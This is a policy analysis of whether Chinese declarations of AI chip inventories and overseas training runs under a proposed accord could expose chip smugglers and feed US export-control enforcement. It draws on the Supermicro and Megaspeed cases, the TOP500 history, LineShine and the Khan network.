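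They can also use foreign customs data, the seller's audits and people in the trade. Epoch AI notes that reporters can find dealers on China's grey market, partly because the dealers want customers to find them.

The Supermicro case involves most of these kinds of evidence. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send American AI servers, computers that each hold several AI chips, to China without a licence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the allegations without naming the manufacturer. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed that the three were associated with the company, which is not a defendant. One of them was a senior vice president and board member.

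The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed it would use them itself. They also allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. They don't say how much of the rest went there, though Epoch AI quotes a passage from the indictment that says most of the servers did. Epoch assumes the diverted share was between half and all of the $2.5 billion. The full $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e.

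Supermicro's compliance staff audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later carried out its own inspection. Prosecutors say the defendants had filled a warehouse with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and that surveillance cameras recorded some of the preparations. Prosecutors also cite encrypted messages about quantities and destinations. The Justice Department does not explain how investigators obtained the messages or whether an informant helped. These are all allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

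The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. Thairath Online, a Thai news site, cites Malaysian and Indonesian customs data showing that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI converts this to about 111,000 H100e, assuming that most were Blackwells. According to Epoch, Megaspeed appears to be a different company from the buyer in the Supermicro indictment.

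The missing 50,000 could have gone to China or been in storage. Jensen Huang, by then reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that data centres often keep servers in their boxes for weeks or months. He also said that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look in all the boxes, after which Nvidia's top lawyer put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang accepted that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China but said that Nvidia had no proof against Megaspeed (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. Huang has acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, so an outside audit would be stronger evidence than his testimony.

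In a statement carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows US export controls. Epoch AI acknowledges that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing. Epoch also cites firmer evidence, a plea deal in a case against a company called Hao Global, but that deal covers only 1,776 H100s.

A Chinese inventory could have helped with both investigations. A genuine serial number belongs to only one machine, so if China had declared a server that auditors had just seen in a Southeast Asian warehouse, either the server in the warehouse was a fake or China's entry was false. In the Megaspeed case, investigators could have checked the inventory for the missing chips. If the inventory had been complete and listed none of them, that would have been good evidence in the company's favour.

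### What each item in a declaration could support

An item would be more useful to enforcers the more precisely it identifies a shipment or a company. The table is based on the assumptions that China declared each item honestly and that the United States was free to use it.

| Declared item | What US officials could infer | Action it could support |
|---|---|---|
| National total | The rough size of the smuggled stock, after subtracting legal imports and domestic chips | Changes to the rules or to BIS's budget, but nothing against a named party |
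| Model mix | Which banned chips reached China, and the earliest date they could have arrived | Tighter licensing for one product, or questions to the companies that build servers with it |
| Site address | Where the chips are and, from public records, probably who operates the site | Closer surveillance, or an Entity listing if the operator has military links |
| Owner | Which company has banned chips | An Entity listing, or refusal of that company's next licence |
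| Installation date | Whether the chips arrived before or after a rule, and which shipments could have supplied them | Support for a prosecution, or a check on licensed sales |
| Serial number | The first buyer, from the maker's sales records | Prosecution of the buyer or its brokers, a halt to further sales, or pressure on the country the chips passed through |
| Training-run size and place | The minimum capacity the developer used and, for a run abroad, which country hosted it | Licence refusal for the data centre's operator, or pressure on the host country |

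The actions in the table require different amounts of evidence. To convict someone, a prosecutor must prove to a jury that the person knowingly broke the rules. BIS can add a foreign organisation to the Entity List if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. It needs even less evidence to turn down a licence application. A declaration could therefore have consequences for Chinese companies even if it would never support a criminal case.

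Chinese records already reveal some of these items. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes tax invoices for about 300 servers that Sharetronic Data Technology sold to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million. The invoices named the companies and the server models, and all of those models would have held chips under US controls at the time. The invoices did not show which chips were inside or where Sharetronic had obtained them. BIS could consider listing the company based on such evidence, but could not identify the supplier from it.

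Planning documents can reveal locations in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved data centres whose developers planned to install H100s and H200s. The plans do not show that anyone obtained the chips. If China later declared those models installed at the same sites, US officials would know that the developers had obtained them, and an installation date would help officials work out which shipments to examine.

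### Tracing a serial number

If China honestly declared its national total of AI chips, US analysts could estimate how many of the chips had been smuggled. But the total would not identify any buyers, so US officials would not know whom to charge or which companies to refuse sales to.

Suppose that China also declared a data centre with 500 servers, each holding eight Blackwell chips, and listed their serial numbers. BIS could ask the server maker who bought them. The maker might find that it had sold 400 of them, with 3,200 chips, in April 2025 to one cloud company in Southeast Asia, which had signed a statement that it would use them itself. That statement would probably have been false, and BIS could ask the maker what else the company had bought. Epoch AI similarly argues that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier deals.

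The first buyer of a chip may not be the smuggler. *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*, from Tom's Hardware, explains that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers. A chip may change hands several times afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald write that US sellers are liable for a reseller's diversion only if they knew of it, though they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are liable because US rules continue to apply to the goods. But US investigators need access to a reseller's books to follow the chain, and they usually need help from the reseller's government to get it.

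China would not have to hand over a full list for this to work, because inspectors who read a few serial numbers while checking a declared total could expose a large smuggling route. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in about 466,000 chips by the end of 2025. If all of the 80,000 or so chips in the Supermicro allegations reached China, they made up about 17 per cent. Suppose inspectors read the numbers on *n* smuggled chips chosen at random. The chance that at least one came from a route with share *s* of the stock is

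1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

When *s* is 17 per cent, checking ten chips gives a chance of about 85 per cent. If a dealer supplied only 1 per cent of the stock, inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to reach 95 per cent. A single data centre probably has only a few suppliers, so inspectors would do better to read a few numbers at many sites than many at one.

Inspectors would also have to make sure the numbers were genuine. Given the allegations in the Supermicro case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether machines work and examine the labels for tampering.

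### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is not smuggled, so neither its serial number nor its model name shows a violation. The November 2026 rule depends on how much capacity the data centre provides to Chinese companies. Its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals 758 H100s at about 15,830 TPP each, or roughly 300 Blackwells. That many H100s would need only about a megawatt of power, so almost any site that trains large models would exceed the threshold.

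US officials could use a declared training run to calculate whether the developer had exceeded the threshold. Suppose a Chinese developer reported a 100-day run in Malaysia that used 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so at 40 per cent of peak speed the developer would have needed about 10,000 H100s, or 13 times the threshold.

The conclusion would hold even if the assumptions were wrong. If the chips had run at full speed without interruption, the developer would still have needed about 4,000 H100s. If it had also doubled their speed by using 8-bit numbers, it would have needed about 2,000. US officials would therefore know that the run exceeded the threshold even if the declaration listed no chips.

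A cluster exactly at the threshold, running for 100 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, could complete about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations on 16-bit numbers. If an accord covered only runs above 10²⁵ operations, practically every 100-day overseas run that China declared would exceed the US limit. A safety accord would probably target the largest runs, which are also the most likely to cause trouble for the companies that host them.

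The host might be easy to identify, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 14 megawatts, and few operators in any one country would have had that much capacity available to a Chinese client on the declared dates. US officials could check those operators against customs data and licence applications. A run spread over several sites would also suggest that the operator had linked them, in which case BIS would add up their capacity.

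The declaration would not prove a violation by itself. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies when an exporter or later seller has "knowledge" at the time of the transaction that the chips will be used this way. A run two years after the sale is weak evidence of what the seller knew. The date of the run also matters, because BIS's earlier advice had allowed such rentals. But an operator that hosted a declared run in 2027 without a licence would have trouble getting more chips.

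The operator would bear most of this risk, although it is not a party to the accord and would have had no say in what China declared. Unlike a data centre in China, it also depends on continued access to American chips. Megaspeed's experience suggests that other companies react quickly to this kind of risk. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that the operator of a Malaysian site ended Megaspeed's contract after the US investigation began and gave its 68.4 megawatts to another customer. Megaspeed lost enough power for almost 50,000 H100s before any court had ruled on the allegations.

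### Can BIS act on what it learns?

US officials have less power over chips that are already in mainland China. They cannot seize the chips, and a Chinese owner does not need US permission to keep using them. They can still penalise the suppliers, but that is slow when the suppliers are abroad. BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, but a criminal case requires an arrest and often an extradition. One of the three men in the Supermicro case was still at large when the Justice Department announced the charges.

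Smugglers can also replace the middlemen they lose. Epoch AI found middlemen in every diversion case it knew of and estimates that they handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips. If a declared serial number led BIS to list a small dealer, the dealer's customers could switch to another one.

A very large buyer would be harder to replace, because sellers look more closely at large orders. In one case that Epoch describes, a broker's $120 million order was big enough for Nvidia to require an inspection of the installation. Since the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations account for almost 90 per cent of the volume on Epoch's list, stopping a few buyers might reduce smuggling considerably. However, journalists and investigators are more likely to notice large schemes, so small dealers could account for a larger share of smuggling than they do on the list.

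BIS would struggle to pursue all the leads from a full inventory. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, more than twice its 2025 budget. Avellar and Grunewald think the bureau would be short of resources even with that budget, and they describe its technology as outdated. They favour checks that exporters or outside auditors could carry out, although BIS has no system for accrediting auditors.

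These limits affect prosecutions more than efforts to cut off supply, so a declaration would probably stop shipments to a suspicious buyer sooner and more often than it would lead to prison sentences. Makers could quickly match thousands of serial numbers against their sales records, and BIS could ask them to stop supplying the buyer without first proving a crime. In the Supermicro case, BIS halted shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before prosecutors made their allegations public.

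### What Washington may learn without an accord

Congress may soon require some of the same information from companies that sell and use the chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills that lawmakers wanted to add to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that the Chip Security Act was one of the three bills leaders had agreed to include.

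The measure was not yet law on 4 December, as Congress had not released the final text of the defence bill or voted on it. A similar chip measure had been dropped from the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. Beijing had objected in July, when lawmakers first moved to add the three bills (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". Regular audits at the buyer's site would meet the requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that a buyer who knows when auditors are coming can move things beforehand. Alternatives to audits include written assurances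 from companies and signals from the chips.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association disputed whether such signals would work, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

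Nvidia itself has since adopted a form of tracking. On 30 November it announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software estimates a chip's location partly from how long messages take to travel to and from it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about half a per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

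Location verification works by timing a chip's reply to a server. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence of distance, because network congestion can also cause delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China.

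Location checks could show U.S. officials that a chip is missing, but often not where it went. A chip sends no signal while it is in a box or if a smuggler never connects it to the maker's network. If thousands of chips sold to one buyer sent no signal, BIS would know whom to question without China's help. A Chinese inventory would also show where the chips went and who owns them now.

The November rule will also produce more records, because it requires licence applications and reports for chips going to the five countries it singled out for diversion risk. Data centres that have BIS's advance approval to receive controlled chips must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year. If officials enforced all of these rules well, serial numbers from China would provide less new information about chips sold from 2027 onwards than about earlier ones.

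The March text of the Chip Security Act covers chip exports and transfers, so it would probably not apply to smuggled chips already in Chinese data centres. Smugglers are thought to have brought in hundreds of thousands of chips by the end of 2025, and a detailed inventory would still give US officials evidence about them that they could not easily get elsewhere.

Tracking also does not show who is using a chip. A Blackwell chip confirmed to be in Malaysia is where it should be, even if a Chinese developer is training a model on it. To find out, BIS would have to rely on operators' disclosures or on audits of how they allocate capacity to customers. Avellar and Grunewald describe such audits as new to export control and relatively intrusive. If China declared its overseas training runs, Washington could check what operators report against those declarations.

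## Have earlier disclosures led to tighter controls?

China has never declared its AI chips to the United States, so evidence of how the United States would use such a declaration has to come from other kinds of disclosure. The closest precedent is the TOP500, a public ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Chinese laboratories entered their best machines for years, but stopped after the United States put several of the laboratories on the Entity List.

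The ranking's organisers have published it every June and November since 1993. Entry is voluntary. An operator runs High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test that times a computer solving a huge set of equations with 64-bit numbers, and submits the score. The published entry usually names the site, the builder and the processors, so it is much like a declaration of a single machine.

### China's leading machines and the US response

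Chinese machines came first in 11 of the 20 lists of the world's fastest supercomputers published from 2010 to 2019, according to VOA's *Who is the strongest computer in the world?*. Tianhe-1A led in late 2010, Tianhe-2 from 2013 to 2015, and Sunway TaihuLight in 2016 and 2017. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which belongs to the Chinese military, built both Tianhe machines. Both relied on American chips, which in Tianhe-2 came from Intel.

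NUDT planned to upgrade Tianhe-2 with newer Intel processors. In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel it would need a licence to supply them, then refused to grant one. The refusal became public in April 2015, two months after BIS added NUDT and three national supercomputing centres to the Entity List. Chinese engineers instead upgraded Tianhe-2 with an accelerator of their own design. TaihuLight, which took first place in June 2016, used only Chinese processors.

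BIS listed five more Chinese supercomputing organisations in June 2019 and another seven in April 2021. The second group included the centre in Wuxi that houses TaihuLight.

Sources disagree about when China stopped submitting its best machines. insideHPC dates the withdrawal to 2017, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* to around 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) to 2023. They may be dating different events. A Chinese machine last led the old rankings in 2017, but China still had more systems on the list than any other country in mid-2022, as Chik reported in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. The date matters because a withdrawal in 2017 could not have been a reaction to the listings of 2019 and 2021.

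### The reasons people gave for the withdrawal

The most direct testimony comes from a Chinese scientist involved with the ranking who spoke anonymously in 2022. He said submissions had "halted indefinitely" and blamed "trade frictions" with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. He did not say that any particular entry had led to a sanction.

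Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the TOP500, has offered two more specific explanations. In 2022 he guessed that an entry might reveal where China's newest processors were made. He suspected TSMC, and told VOA that Washington might then stop the company from making chips for China. A year later he speculated that a Chinese machine in first place might "cause the US to take actions against China", as Xin reported in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese researchers had also told him they were not allowed to submit. That is evidence of a ban, but Dongarra was guessing at the reasons for it.

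The fear about TSMC was reasonable. TSMC made chips for Phytium, a Chinese processor designer, until BIS listed the company in April 2021, and then stopped taking new orders from it.

Foreign specialists knew of at least two exascale computers (machines that reach at least one exaflop) despite their absence from the ranking, because Chinese scientists had published research done on them. But without ranking entries, outsiders lacked standard test scores and official descriptions of the hardware.

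China also kept publishing a domestic ranking of its top 100 systems, but with some details removed. In the edition that insideHPC described in January 2025, the top entry was a "supercomputing center host system" with 160,000 processors and a score of 620 petaflops (0.62 exaflops). The list gave no product name for this system and omitted the known exascale machines. insideHPC calls fear of further sanctions the "consensus theory" for this secrecy. That consensus is weak evidence of what Chinese officials were thinking because it comes from outside observers, although it matches the anonymous scientist's account.

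### What the listing notices relied on

BIS publishes brief reasons when it adds an organisation to the Entity List. None of the three notices mentions scores or positions, though one might expect them to if high rankings had caused the listings.

| Notice | Chinese organisations added | Stated grounds | Could the TOP500 have supplied them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT and the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | American processors in Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and suspected nuclear weapons work | The processors, but not the nuclear work |
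| June 2019 | Sugon, three affiliates and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute | Military customers, army ownership and a leading role in exascale development | No |
| April 2021 | Four national centres and three chip designers | Buying American goods for work that supports the military or weapons programmes | No |

BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) comes closest to using information from the TOP500 ranking. It says that NUDT built the two Tianhe machines with American processors, which anyone could have read in the ranking. But the US government could also have learned this from Intel, which knew where its chips had gone. The more serious charge was that the machines were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". A Linpack score cannot show that, and BIS did not give its source for the belief. The notice says that the committee in charge of the list consults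 classified and law-enforcement information when it considers removing names, so it probably had similar material when it added these ones.

BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) gives better evidence that disclosure can harm the company that discloses. BIS listed Sugon, a supercomputer manufacturer, partly because it had "publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses". Those statements concerned Sugon's customers, not the speed of its machines.

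BIS also wrote that Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT were leading China's development of exascale computing. *U.S. Targets China's Supercomputing Push With New Export Restrictions* (O'Keeffe, 2019) described the listings as aimed at that effort. So Washington did care about performance, but it was responding to what China planned to build, since no machine on the TOP500 had reached an exaflop by 2019.

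The same notice added an alias and four addresses to NUDT's entry because the university had bought goods under another name after its first listing. Officials must have learned that from purchase records or informants, since rankings do not cover procurement. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) likewise bases all seven additions on purchases of American goods and mentions no machine.

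The timing does not suggest a quick reaction to the rankings either. Tianhe-2 had led the rankings for 14 months when the Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement on Intel. TaihuLight first took the top spot in June 2016, and BIS did not add the Wuxi centre to the Entity List until almost five years later. BIS also added Sugon, whose machines had never ranked first.

A high TOP500 ranking may have led officials to scrutinize a laboratory, and a notice would not record that. But the laboratories with the fastest machines often worked for the military, so Washington had reason to investigate them whether or not they entered the ranking. The TOP500 history is good evidence that Chinese scientists feared sanctions, but much weaker evidence that their disclosures caused any.

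The United States imposed new controls even after China stopped disclosing its newest supercomputers. In October 2022, BIS restricted supplies for any Chinese supercomputer with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. The rule covered China's newest machines even though they were absent from the list and had no official scores.

### LineShine

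China returned to the top of the TOP500 supercomputer ranking on 23 June 2026 with LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its score as 2.198 exaflops, about a fifth more than El Capitan, the American machine it displaced. LineShine runs on general-purpose processors (CPUs) called LX2s, which have built-in circuits for AI arithmetic. It has no GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI data centres.

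It is less impressive for AI. On a test that allows lower-precision arithmetic, it came fourth, with less than half of El Capitan's score. The machine's theoretical peak on 16-bit numbers is about 11 exaflops, or roughly 11,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figures imply that this is about 1 per cent of China's total from legally imported and domestic AI chips at the end of 2025.

LineShine's designers disclosed a lot about how it works but not who made its chips. Dongarra inspected the machine before the ranking came out. His *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) describes its processors, memory, network, software and power use, but says the processor's exact model, fabrication process and manufacturer "are not stated". Jon Peddie Research identifies Huawei as the chip's vendor in *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs*. Tom's Hardware adds that an earlier pilot system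 reportedly ran on Huawei servers.

Tom's Hardware names SMIC as the obvious manufacturer of the LX2, since US rules should prevent Huawei from using TSMC. That inference is plausible but weak, because Huawei got around those rules for its Ascend chips, and LineShine's development began in 2023, before researchers exposed how Huawei had done so. Nobody outside the project has published an examination of an LX2.

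Even without a manufacturer's name, US analysts can use the technical details to estimate how much high-bandwidth memory LineShine needed. Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of it, and LineShine has about 45,000 LX2s. If each memory stack holds 8 gigabytes, the machine needed around 180,000 stacks. China's stockpile of foreign memory could easily have supplied that many, so LineShine is not evidence of smuggling.

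The figures also allow a rough calculation of TPP. Dongarra lists 241 trillion operations a second for one LX2 on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 3,900, below the main US threshold of 4,800. His figure for 8-bit numbers gives about 7,700, well above the threshold. The difference could matter if a Chinese company asked a foreign factory to make such a processor.

### Why China disclosed it

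LineShine's designers told Dongarra during his visit to China that they had built the machine without government money and so felt free to submit it, according to a news story that World Trade Scanner reposted as *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*. This suggests that the earlier restriction applied to publicly funded machines. Their account is hard to check, and LineShine is housed in a national supercomputing centre.

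Analysts saw a political motive. Experts told Reuters that China probably wanted to gain recognition for its chip design and show its self-sufficiency. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, said China hoped to persuade the world that export controls were useless. Chinese media had promoted the project as a rival to El Capitan before the ranking appeared, as in Xin's *China targets top spot in supercomputing with fully domestic, CPU-only machine* (2026). When LineShine kept its position in November, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, published *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026).

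LineShine's builders also had less to lose than most from disclosing it. The 2021 notice put the Shenzhen centre on the Entity List and gave "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" as one of its aliases. TOP500 lists an organisation of that name as LineShine's builder. If the chips are domestic too, Washington has few direct ways left to punish the centre for the disclosure. A Chinese internet company that still buys Nvidia chips would take a much larger risk by making a similar disclosure.

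Another Chinese entry followed in November, this time with its chips identified. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that the new system, from China Telecom, uses processors from Hygon and accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese companies. Hygon processors had last appeared on the TOP500 in November 2018, seven months before BIS listed the company. China's return is still small, with 18 systems on the November list compared with 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

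### Did restrictions follow?

At least one American expert immediately called for new controls. In the same World Trade Scanner story that announced the ranking, Goodrich said that CPUs were "a loophole in the current regulations" and that Washington should restrict both their export to China and their manufacture for Chinese customers.

By early December, BIS had not announced a control aimed at LineShine or the kind of processor it uses. The November 2026 rule's tighter conditions for foreign chip factories could affect a future LX2. But the summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes that change as a way to oversee Chinese companies that use chip factories in third countries, and does not mention supercomputers.

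BIS's latest additions to the Entity List, made on 24 November, were a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies affiliated with Megaspeed, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Investigators did not need a Chinese disclosure, because they had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive.

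The lack of a US response to LineShine so far is some evidence that Washington does not automatically punish China for revealing a powerful machine. It does not show that disclosure is safe, because five months is a short time for export policy and BIS had little reason to list LineShine's builder a second time.

### Procurement records and the limits of 2023

American researchers have also used information that Chinese institutions published for domestic reasons. Chinese government bodies and military units publish many of their tenders, and company registries show who owns the winning bidders. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology used such records in *Silicon Twist* (2022) to study how the Chinese military obtains AI chips. It could identify 97 chips in the purchase records, and American companies had designed nearly all of them.

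Two months later, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China, citing the risk of military use. The broader rule followed in October. *Silicon Twist* gave officials public evidence for a concern they already had, but the order of events does not show that it caused either decision.

China's reaction is easier to trace. In 2023, Chinese data providers cut off or reduced foreign customers' access to company registrations, procurement documents, patents and academic papers. That May, the Wall Street Journal reported that American think tanks' use of such records had helped prompt the restrictions. Chinese officials had apparently concluded that ordinary public records were helping Washington, and they were willing to make things harder for foreign investors to limit that help.

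The restrictions did not close every source. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (November 2026) traced a purchase through a notice on the Chinese government's procurement site. The centre, which BIS listed in 2021, had bought Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and small DGX Spark computers for about $22,000. The notice named the buyer, the products and the Tianjin company that had won the contract.

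The purchase was too small to affect China's compute. The notice also did not specify which version of the RTX 5090 the centre had bought, and Nvidia made special versions for China. That matters less for a listed buyer, because selling it even a product on open sale in China may require a US licence. BIS could use the notice to start asking questions about the Tianjin supplier.

### The request to chip companies in 2021

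In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, BIS asked chipmakers and their customers for information about the supply chain. It asked manufacturers about their inventories, unfilled orders and largest customers for each product. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government could compel companies that did not cooperate.

Chinese state media called the request coercive and argued that customer data from TSMC and Samsung could help Washington target Chinese buyers. The data did not belong to China, so Beijing could not withhold it. TSMC responded by the November deadline but said it had not disclosed information about individual customers.

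The Commerce Department received more than 150 responses and published a summary in January 2022. Its best-known finding was that chip buyers' median inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. The Biden administration used the results to argue for subsidising American chip factories, and Congress approved the subsidies that summer.

No public evidence shows that BIS used the responses for export controls. However, BIS wrote the October 2022 restrictions within a year of collecting them, and outsiders cannot tell what its staff had learned from them. China negotiated the terms of the audit agreement it signed with the United States in 2022, but it did not negotiate any terms for this request. The episode is therefore poor evidence of misuse, but it shows why a buyer might worry when an enforcement agency collects data for another purpose.

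### Libya and the Khan network

Libya is the clearest case of a government's disclosures helping to expose its suppliers. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya had bought uranium enrichment equipment and a nuclear weapon design from a network run by A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme.

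American and British intelligence agencies had been watching the network for years before Libya's public disclosure. In October 2003 they had a ship called the *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of parts that a Malaysian company had made for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The seizure may have added to the pressure on Gaddafi.

Libya's cooperation added evidence that intelligence agencies could not easily have obtained or used openly. Inspectors examined the equipment, read the documents and interviewed the officials who had done the buying. This allowed the International Atomic Energy Agency to trace goods to workshops and brokers in several countries.

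Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day. Prosecutors brought cases against some of his associates in South Africa, Germany and Switzerland, though the Swiss case did not end until 2012. The US government publicly identified leading members of the network, whereas the UN inspectors in Iraq had withheld many suppliers' names.

Tighter controls also followed. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to maintain effective export controls on materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The discovery of Khan's network was one of the main reasons for the resolution. Of these cases, Libya's has the strongest link from a buyer's disclosure to action against its suppliers, and then to new rules.

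But Libya was giving up its programme, and the United States flew the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee within weeks. Libya no longer needed Khan's suppliers, so it lost little by exposing them, and it expected the United States to lift sanctions in return. Under an AI accord, China would keep its data centres and go on buying chips to replace old ones and expand the centres. If its inventory exposed a dealer, Chinese companies could lose a supplier they still depended on.

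## Would the risk be enough to keep China from declaring honestly?

Losing suppliers would be a strong reason for China to refuse an inventory, but no Chinese official appears to have given that reason in public. Beijing's official complaints are about the export controls themselves. Kimmel's September 2026 article *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* mentions an op-ed in Chinese state media that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. That accusation is about American motives and doesn't show what Beijing thinks Washington would do with a list of chips.

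### Who has raised the concern?

The closest Chinese argument is about a different policy. In early 2026 BIS drafted, then dropped, a worldwide licensing rule with conditions that depended on how many chips a buyer wanted. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), anyone who wanted more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had to tell the US government what the data centre was for, who rented capacity in it and how its models were built. The Fudan researchers call this "one-way transparency". They also object to location tracking and to US officials inspecting servers and reading operating logs. They warn that if a chip left its approved location or was put to an unapproved use, its users could face penalties under General Prohibition Ten.

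The Fudan researchers were writing about companies that apply to BIS for chips, many of them in Europe and Southeast Asia. Their argument may not apply to chip declarations under an accord, even though an accord might need much of the same information and some of the same checks.

Other Chinese scholars write about trust in more general terms. In a Tsinghua University collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) discuss what the two governments could work on together. Sun Chenghao writes that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term. Xiao Qian urges Washington not to treat every part of AI governance as containment. Neither discusses chip declarations.

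Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, describe systematic sanctions as a feature of current US policy but still see considerable room for cooperation on safety. Suspicion of US sanctions has not stopped Lu Chuanying, a prominent Chinese scholar, from studying how the two countries could verify AI commitments. Lu has since worked with Chinese and Western colleagues on *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which presents verification as a way to widen cooperation.

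Western writers have come closer to the specific claim. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, thinks China may see proposals for compute declarations as "a covert way to contain its rise". Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an accord under which both countries would declare large training runs in advance. He argues that checking these declarations could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks lie. Knowing China's bottlenecks would largely show which export controls are constraining it. Daley also expects export-control authorities to help carry out the accord.

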